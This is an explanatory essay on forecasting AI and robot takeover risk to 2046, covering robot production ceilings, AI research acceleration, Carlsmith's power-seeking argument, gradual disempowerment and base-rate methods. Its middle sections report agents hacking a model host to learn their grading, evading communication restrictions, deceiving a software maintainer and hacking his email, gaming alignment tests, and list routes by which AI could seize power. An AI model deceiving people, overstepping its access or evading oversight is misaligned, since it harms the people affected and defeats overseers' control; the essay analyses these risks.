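The low starting point also makes the trend hard to extend, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can do little useful work, so their purchases are weak evidence of demand from households or factories. Denain and Rivière call the current growth "probably anomalous" and consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because businesses already use those robots for inspection and security.

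The years a forecaster chooses can matter just as much. Factories were making close to hundreds of thousands of robot arms a year in the 1990s. Output then stayed roughly flat for years, until China's manufacturing expansion set off new growth in the 2010s. A forecaster who extended the trend from the flat years would have missed that growth, while extending the 2010s trend would have missed the slow growth since 2022.

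The production trends in the table cover only three yearly steps. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of expected error requires more than three, because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data.

When the record is that short, a forecaster might use the growth rate of a more established product. If humanoid production grew only as fast as drone production has, it would reach about 2.5 million a year in 2045, compared with 87,000 if it grew as fast as robot arm production. The choice of reference class therefore matters more than any detail of the fitting, as it did for the base rates of past forecasts.

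### Gears, factories and wartime production

An alternative is to ask what a factory needs and how quickly its suppliers could provide more. Denain and Rivière found that most components would not limit production soon. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for instance, so even a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them.

The tightest limit is on reducers, precision gears between a motor and a joint that convert fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A typical humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none were used for anything else. If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would reach that ceiling in about 2028.

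Suppliers can raise the limit that reducers place on robot production, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand. But widespread use of dexterous hands like those on Tesla's current Optimus robot, which have about 50 actuators each, could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. The most humanlike robots could therefore be the hardest to produce in large numbers.

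Factories also take time to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Companies in China manage this in about six to nine months at the fastest, while new plants in most Western countries take two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

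To estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American fighter plane production was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and by 2.8 a year afterwards. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Even with massive government funding, America's synthetic rubber industry needed four years to grow from almost nothing.

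These wartime comparisons could lead us to underestimate or overestimate how fast robot production will grow. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any wartime programme, but governments at war can order car makers to build tanks. Wartime production also fell sharply as soon as demand disappeared, so a trend fitted in 1943 would have greatly overestimated production in 1946.

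Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They consider a production rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Simply extending the 2022–2025 trend gives about 75 million humanoids in the world by 2031.

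### AI that speeds up AI research

All these calculations assume that the causes of a trend stay roughly the same. For AI, the most discussed reason to doubt this assumption is that AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI.

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores.

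The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They now all expect that AI will probably become good enough during 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

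A constant speed-up would make the trend steeper but leave it exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if better AI produces ever larger speed-ups. Suppose the doubling time is now 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, and the formula reaches infinity in late 2029. No real ability can become infinite, so some limit would have to slow the growth first. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, there are only 21 doublings in twenty years, compared with 67 at a constant pace.

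After one year, the accelerating version would have multiplied task length by 14 and the slowing version by 8. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, which is much wider than the gap between the two versions. A forecaster using this measure could therefore be unable to tell for a year or more whether AI progress was heading for an explosion or a slowdown.

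METR compared an exponential trend with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and the exponential fitted much better. But that comparison used models released up to March 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Judgement could be one bottleneck, since developers cannot easily reward success that is vague or slow to appear, as it is in choosing a promising research direction. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but according to Newsroom America the best recent models have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. If they keep improving at this kind of work, an important reason to doubt that progress will speed up will weaken.

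### Other breaks in the trends

Robots could also help build robots. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this out of their estimates because it would matter only after factories had produced many capable machines. They expect it to shorten the later stages of growth.

Using robots for final assembly would do little to raise the ceiling on robot production. The paper's estimates imply that 40,000 to 120,000 workers could staff factories that make ten million humanoids a year, or at least 80 robots per worker. Replacing all of those workers would take about 1% of one year's output. Robots would speed up production much more if they could build factories, make reducers and do the other work on which the assembly lines depend.

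Limits on money, energy and data could slow both trends. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of AI's recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers could expand this quickly while it took only a small share of their spending on computing. If it began at 1% of the total and grew tenfold a year, it would take up the whole budget in two years and could then grow only as fast as the budget. The article therefore forecast that in 2026 or 2027, growth in time horizons would slow from about tenfold a year towards its earlier pace of threefold. Time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

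Electricity could impose a similar limit if developers needed power faster than utilities could supply it. Robot development may be limited by a shortage of data from the physical world. A program can practise on thousands of computers at once, but a robot has to handle real objects at the speed of its own arms. Robots would also have to be capable enough to put to work before they could collect this data on a large scale.

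People might also slow a trend on purpose, as Krüger and Dolriis suggested in their fifth reason. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecasts. The effect of a slowdown would depend mainly on how long it lasted. With a seven-month doubling time, a one-year pause would leave task length in 2046 at about a third of what it would otherwise have been. Halving the pace for the full twenty years would reduce it by a factor of about 145,000.

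Nuclear power is a partial precedent for government restrictions on AI, since Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of making electricity cleaner and safer has affected its price trend. But METR's trend covers no period in which governments held AI back, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how likely governments are to do so or how well it would work.

### Near-term ranges and physical ceilings

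Production limits can rule out some forms of robot domination for the next few years. Denain and Rivière's highest figure, based only on the wartime comparisons, is 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, or roughly one for every 275 people in the world. Factories would reach that rate only at the end of the period, so they would have built fewer than 30 million in total. An uprising by humanoids that outnumber soldiers and police everywhere is therefore not realistic before 2031, however capable their software is.

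The same limits are much weaker for other machines. In the scenario of surging demand, drone makers could be producing 100–200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, and possibly 300–500 million. An AI program needs no reducers, and copying it onto existing computers takes almost no time. Limits on humanoid production therefore would not prevent AI systems from gaining irreversible control.

A ceiling on robot production in 2030 also wouldn't apply to 2038 or 2046, because suppliers would have eight or sixteen more years to build factories, and robots might be doing much of the building. Making ten million humanoids a year from 2031 to 2046 would add up to 160 million, or one for every fifty people. That total is physically possible, but we can't estimate its probability from the current trend because it depends on whether robots become useful enough for people to buy them.

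Large numbers of robots would not amount to domination. Wheeled robots are already the most numerous type, with 33 million built in 2025, and most of them are vacuum cleaners that their owners can switch off.

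## Asking whether capable machines would come to control people

Production figures and test scores measure how many machines exist and what they can do, but not whether machines would try to take control, whether people would hand it to them, or whether people could take it back.

### From clumsy hands to no uprising

The reassurance Krüger and Dolriis gave in 2018 depends on the unstated premise that machines can take control from people only if robots have human-like physical skills. That premise is doubtful, because people with power over millions rarely exercise it physically themselves. A president commands an army by speaking, and a central bank changes the cost of borrowing by announcing an interest rate. An AI system could rule in the same way if people or machines obeyed its orders.

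Dexterous robots matter more for keeping control than for gaining it. Power stations, data centres and chip factories need technicians to repair them, and if the technicians refused to work for an AI system, its computers would eventually stop. The system's control might therefore not be irreversible, which requires that nobody could take power back within a year. But human rulers have also depended on workers who disliked them, and have used wages, threats and propaganda to keep them working. An AI system could try the same methods, so a lack of dexterous robots makes lasting machine control harder but doesn't rule it out.

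### Routes that do not need robot bodies

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm, which could lead to rule by a few. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, which could lead to AI seizing power by force. Systemic risks arise from the way AI changes a whole society, and could lead to humans gradually losing control even if no single AI system behaves badly.

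The most detailed account of how a misaligned system might gain power comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. This table draws mainly on Carlsmith's list:

| Route | What an AI system could do | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Existing machines | Hack or rent computers to run more copies of itself, or take over automated factories, drones and power grids | Cyber defences improve too, large-scale computing is costly and noticeable, and much equipment still needs human workers |
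| Individual people | Pay, persuade, deceive or blackmail them into doing what it cannot do | It needs money and secrecy, and anyone it approaches could report it |
| Institutions | Sell useful services, lobby, support politicians, or spread mistrust that weakens oversight | Laws, human opponents and rival AI systems stand in the way |

AI agents have already tried small versions of the first two routes. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation would grade them. Other agents used an old wiki site to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

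Another incident involved deceiving a person. According to Field, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer became an obstacle, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

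In both cases the agents got around human restrictions without any physical skill. They were trying to do well on a task, though, and deceiving one programmer is far from commanding an army.

Christiano has also described how the second and third routes might work against a government, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. An AI system could recruit human allies and set groups with conflicting goals against each other. If the government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether officials or technology companies were abusing AI.

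Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is much easier than getting it. An AI system that outperforms the best individual experts may still lose to a large organization, especially one with trustworthy AI systems of its own. Misaligned systems might also compete with one another.

Carlsmith considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories especially valuable to an AI system seeking power, because they would let it build things without human help. The technical obstacles of 2018 therefore lower the probability of a takeover somewhat, even though they do not show that there will be no uprising.

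### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's main argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people.

Such a system might seek power even if nobody gave it that goal, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, which leaves radioactive contamination that is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

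The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies the probabilities so far:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
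| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise a probability of only 40% because there are good reasons for and against it. Developers train AI by selecting systems that perform well, without directly choosing or understanding their objectives. But testing may expose many problems before a system goes into use, and training against visible power-seeking may remove much of it.

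The fifth premise requires far more than the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and by one estimate that Carlsmith cites, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Societies have survived damage on that scale. But if AI systems had already done that much damage by seeking power, people would have failed to prevent the problem at several earlier points.

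In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the individual premises. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps the original figures for the next three gets a 10.4% probability of disempowerment (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40).

For the claim about robots, the product after five premises, 5.4%, is more relevant than the final product, because domination need not be a catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition. Carlsmith's period ends in 2070, so someone who accepts the 5.4% should give a lower probability to permanent disempowerment by 2046.

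All these figures are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six probabilities of 46% multiply to about 1%, and six of 86% to about 40%, so moderate differences on each premise can separate a sceptic from someone who is very worried. Carlsmith also admits to having friends and colleagues who are mostly concerned about the risk, and to a general suspicion that such specific visions of the future tend to be wrong.

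The argument's structure may be more useful than its product because it helps people find where they disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the premises to narrower claims that researchers can examine separately. One such claim is that some AI systems will detect whether they are being trained or used.

### Does multiplying many stages push the answer down?

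A common objection to splitting an event into many stages is that doing so makes the event look too improbable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses the objection.

People may be reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%. If a forecaster never goes above 90%, multiplying the probabilities of six premises gives at most 53%, and multiplying those of twelve gives at most 28%, however strong the evidence for each premise.

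Forecasters may also estimate the probability of a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard to control, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the premises tend to be true or false together, so the probability that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%.

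The event may happen even if a premise is false. For example, a developer might release a dangerous system by accident, without any strong incentive to use it. The product of the probabilities is therefore a minimum, and Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer stages can hide how many things have to go wrong. A person asked directly for the chance of a takeover may picture one vivid story and forget that several conditions must all hold. To test whether the number of stages mattered, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original result. Versions of the argument about avoiding catastrophe also gave about a 95% chance of safety.

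These checks are weak, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because anyone who has already settled on 5% will tend to choose new figures that agree with it. A better test would be to randomly assign each person the short or the long version, as ESPAI did with its questions about tasks and occupations.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and customers and states need taxpayers. For example, a person can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns money too.

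If AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply, companies and states would no longer depend on people in this way. Several pressures would then reinforce one another:

- Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals that let AI decide.
- Wages would fall as a share of income, leaving most people with less influence as customers.
- States that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to give citizens a say.
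- AI companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse.

On this view, people could lose influence over society as a whole even if each AI system did what its designers intended. For example, a hospital, a bank and a ministry could each have good reasons to let obedient AI make more of their decisions.

One reply is that people can keep authority without doing useful work. Pensioners vote, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. As long as the law protects these rights, people could live on the profits of AI and still decide how to use it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these rights depend on institutions that AI would also transform. If AI systems did the work of officials and police, governments would no longer need human cooperation, and citizens would lose the protection that this need gives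 them.

Oil states offer a partial comparison, since their governments need little tax from workers. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on workers' taxes, though Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and engineers.

The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and Kulveit and colleagues set no date. If labour's share of US income fell from 60% by one percentage point every year from 2026, it would still be 40% in 2046. That would be an enormous change after a century of stability, but people would still be doing much paid work. Humans would therefore lose control completely by this route before 2046 only if the change were much faster, or if political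 decisions passed to machines well ahead of jobs.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually. Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, innovation turns it into a product such as a code editor, and diffusion happens slowly as people adopt the product and change how they work. Better models do not immediately transform society because there is a large gap between models and useful products.

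A rapid loss of control is less likely if organizations give AI systems important powers only after the systems have proved reliable in smaller jobs, because people then have many chances to notice problems.

*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) uses Waymo as an example. The company began with safety drivers in a sunny suburb of Phoenix before it opened a fully driverless service. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

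Today's AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but expects the protection to fade as organizations rebuild human work around AI. Skorburg worries more about the slower harm from that rebuilding than about a rebellion. Someone who doubts a sudden takeover can therefore have reasons to take gradual disempowerment more seriously.

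Critics reply that a gradual start does not guarantee that change will stay gradual. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035, but argues that slow early effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies.

A stronger reply is that an AI system could cause harm before any customer adopts it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that escapes from its developer's computers.

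Kapoor and Narayanan now concede much of this point. They write that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it causes serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that companies should invest more in control, which means limiting what an AI system can do even if its goals are wrong. They believe known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that control will need more research as agents improve.

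However, people only learn about the incidents they detect. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that more capable systems may produce fewer visible failures because they can better predict which ones humans will notice. The clumsy incidents of 2026 are good evidence that those agents could not hide well, but little evidence about whether the agents of 2036 could, since we would expect clumsy failures first on both Kapoor and Narayanan's view and Carlsmith's.

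### The risk from current AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities that let them undermine control and would have to use them, either by design or because of a fault. Experts' assessments of this scenario ranged from implausible to likely.

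The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), concluded in February that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until a model was in use. The report came out before the incidents described above.

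In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize evaluations more often, than the company believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They found the company's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence.

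The reason for a low risk rating affects how useful it is for forecasting. If people are safe from AI mainly because it can't yet overpower them, the evidence for safety loses value as AI improves. Similarly, a town that stays dry because the river is low hasn't learned whether its flood wall will hold. A low rating for the models of July 2026 supports a claim about those models but gives little support to one about 2038 or 2046.

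The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November METR had much wider access for its review of a related danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

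Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that models may score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game those tests. Cotra considers it hard to confidently set an upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, so a limit for the next twenty years would be even harder to justify.

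### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a much higher estimate in November 2026. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He would expect significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. His reasoning has four main steps:

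1. AI may soon speed up AI research so much that progress becomes explosive. At the current pace, Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year.
2. Developers would probably lose the ability to control their systems at some point in this process. Training rewards AI for high scores, which is different from wanting to help, and Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.
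3. Slowing down halfway would be costly because security at the leading companies is weak. If one company paused, China or another rival could steal its models or methods and continue.
4. Companies and governments may be too inexperienced at judging these risks to notice trouble and respond in time.

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes how an AI takeover might happen. A group of AI agents inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

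METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed somewhat supports the first step, but it does not show that progress will become explosive. There is much less direct evidence for the later steps. AI agents have deceived people and broken out of restricted environments, but no experiment has tested whether AI systems could overthrow a government or whether people could coordinate against them.

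The one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes that companies don't slow down, while the 10% chance of takeover allows for the possibility that they do. Dividing the 10% by one-in-three therefore doesn't show that Christiano thinks superintelligence would take over in about 30% of cases.

Other experts disagree strongly. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the probability at 10–20%, says in the same article that people who give such numbers are making a wild guess. Christiano's expertise is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make his number a measured frequency.

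The warning still conflicts with the claim "not in the next two decades". Anyone who accepts a 10% chance of takeover by late 2027 cannot give a near-zero chance of machine control in 2046, unless they also expect people to regain control by then.

### Warnings and reassurances that change the outcome

Human restraint, the fifth reason Krüger and Dolriis gave, also applies to AI without a body. It may be the most important of the five because it does not depend on what machines can do.

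Carlsmith notes some precedents for restraint: the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents, nuclear weapons seem to have spread less than people in 1950 might have expected, and societies have avoided human cloning. Climate change is a less encouraging case. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but governments still have not solved the problem.

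Some rules already cover loss of control of AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, includes it among the incidents that leading developers should identify and report. A European Union code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk. But the playbook found no common definition of loss of control that people could readily act on, which could make such rules hard to enforce.

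In 2026 the main proposal was to "pace" frontier AI, the most advanced systems. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes the events that led to this proposal. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of development.

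After the warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed laws that would let governments block risky training, and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to go further and stop work on better algorithms immediately.

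Measures to delay dangerous capabilities may have had little effect so far. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled Anthropic's delay as postponing them by a median of two to three days. A forecaster should therefore ask how much difference a measure would make, not just whether somebody has announced one.

A public forecast can change the likelihood of the event it predicts. Suppose a widely trusted forecaster announces a 20% risk of takeover, and governments respond with rules that cut the risk to 5%. Had the forecaster announced 5%, governments would have relaxed and the risk would have been 20%. Either forecast would be wrong because of how governments responded to it. If the true risk falls by one percentage point for every point added to the announced figure, only a forecast of 12.5% would be accurate.

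If a warning leads people to prevent a danger, the forecaster looks like an alarmist. Reassuring people that regulation will prevent a danger can increase that danger, because governments may be less likely to regulate something voters have stopped fearing. One article is unlikely to change national policy, but the same message from many experts might.

Exaggerated warnings can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restrictions might, for example, leave a few companies in control of AI, making rule by a few people more likely. Fear of falling behind could also lead governments to speed up development.

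Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate probabilities for different responses, such as one if governments limit frontier AI training and another if they do not. Christiano partly does this by giving a higher risk if developers go ahead at full speed. Observers can later score only the forecast whose condition came true, but they will not mistake a warning that people acted on for one that was wrong from the start.

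## Putting a probability on the claim and revising it

The probability that forecasters give the claim depends heavily on their method. Laplace's rule alone can give anything from 0.2% to 80% for the chance that machines take control in the twenty years to 2046. Survey-based methods give a few per cent, but for slightly different events. Most of the spread comes from choices that forecasters make before they calculate anything.

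### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer assumes that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

The same reasoning works for an event that has never happened. After n years without it, the chance that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that it does not happen in the next k years is:

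P(no event) = (n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

By the usual account, AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without a machine takeover, so the chance of twenty more is 71/91, or 78%. That leaves 22% for a takeover by 2046. Other starting points give very different results:

| Start of the count | Years without a takeover | Chance of a takeover by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
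| Early farming | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 22% |
| Release of ChatGPT, late 2022 | 4 | 80% |

Every row uses the same fact, that machines have never taken control, but the rows differ in which years count as opportunities for a takeover. This is the problem of choosing a reference class. Counting from early farming includes thousands of years when no machine could have taken over. If the count starts in 2022, there are only four observations, so the answer comes almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption. After n years without a takeover, the rule always gives a 50% chance of one within the next n + 1 years, which for the count from 2022 means by the end of 2031.

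The unit of time matters much less. Counting in months instead of years raises the 80% to 83% and leaves the 22% unchanged.

### Davidson's correction

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains why Laplace's rule gives probabilities that are too high for AGI. Applied from 1956, with no earlier observations, the rule gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Because the rule's initial estimate is far too high, its estimate is still too high after decades of failure.

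Davidson keeps the idea of learning from failures but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the year in which serious attempts began
- what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work
- the chance that the first attempt succeeds
- how quickly failures lower that chance

The chance of success on the first attempt has the largest effect. Davidson looked at several reference classes to choose it. One is a list of eleven major scientific and technical achievements, for which the median time to success was 75 years. Another is technological developments that transformed work and society. Davidson calls the arguments from all these classes fairly weak, and settles on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central value.

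If the first-year chance is 1/N, and failures count as they do in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes:

P(no event) = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For the twenty years to 2046, Davidson's central value gives a 5.1% chance that AGI arrives, and the ends of the range give 1.8% and 10.6%. Someone who thinks that AGI would lead to irreversible control in a tenth of cases would reduce the 5.1% to about a 0.5% chance of such control.

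Davidson's own central estimate for 2036 was 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting computing power. The last two were higher because researchers' work and computing power were growing quickly. Combining the approaches, Davidson reached 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

In a discussion of Davidson (2021), *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested that the correction may count the same evidence twice. We consider AGI ambitious partly because researchers have failed to build it for decades, so lowering the starting probability because AGI is ambitious, and then again for each year of failure, could make the estimate too low. Davidson accepted that knowing about the failures might have made the chosen range too low. Sempere also noted that nobody would have survived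 to record an early AI disaster that killed everyone, so the absence of one from our records is weaker evidence than it seems.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* made the more basic objection that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson defends the trials as only a device for spreading probability over time, and argues that other devices with similar inputs would give similar results.

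A lower starting chance of a takeover can lead to a higher forecast. In an example adapted from Davidson, a forecaster begins in 1956 with a 20% belief that machines can never take over and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule. The rule gave only a 1 in 71 chance of seventy years without a takeover, so by 2026 the forecaster should be about 95% sure that a takeover is impossible. The overall chance for the next twenty years is then about 1.2%. If the forecaster had replaced Laplace's rule with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, an early takeover would have seemed less likely, and the seventy quiet years would have been much weaker evidence that a takeover is impossible. That belief would have risen only to 30%, leaving an overall chance of 7.4%.

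Davidson's method, by design, does not take into account how capable AI systems are. In 2026, AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but the method would give the same answer if the best AI could barely play chess. It is therefore better for setting a starting probability than for making a final estimate.

### Converting a survey answer to twenty years

Many surveys use 2100 as their deadline. The simplest way to convert such an answer to a shorter period is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If P is the risk over T years, the risk over twenty years is:

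1 − (1 − P)^(20/T)

The end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 74 years, so a 10% risk by 2100 becomes a risk of 1 − 0.9^(20/74), or 2.8%, over the first 20 years. The same calculation converts Carlsmith's 5.4% by 2070 to about 2.5% by 2046.

Taking 20/74 of the 10% gives 2.7%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails for large risks. For an 80% risk by 2100, the formula gives 35% over twenty years, while the shortcut gives 22%.

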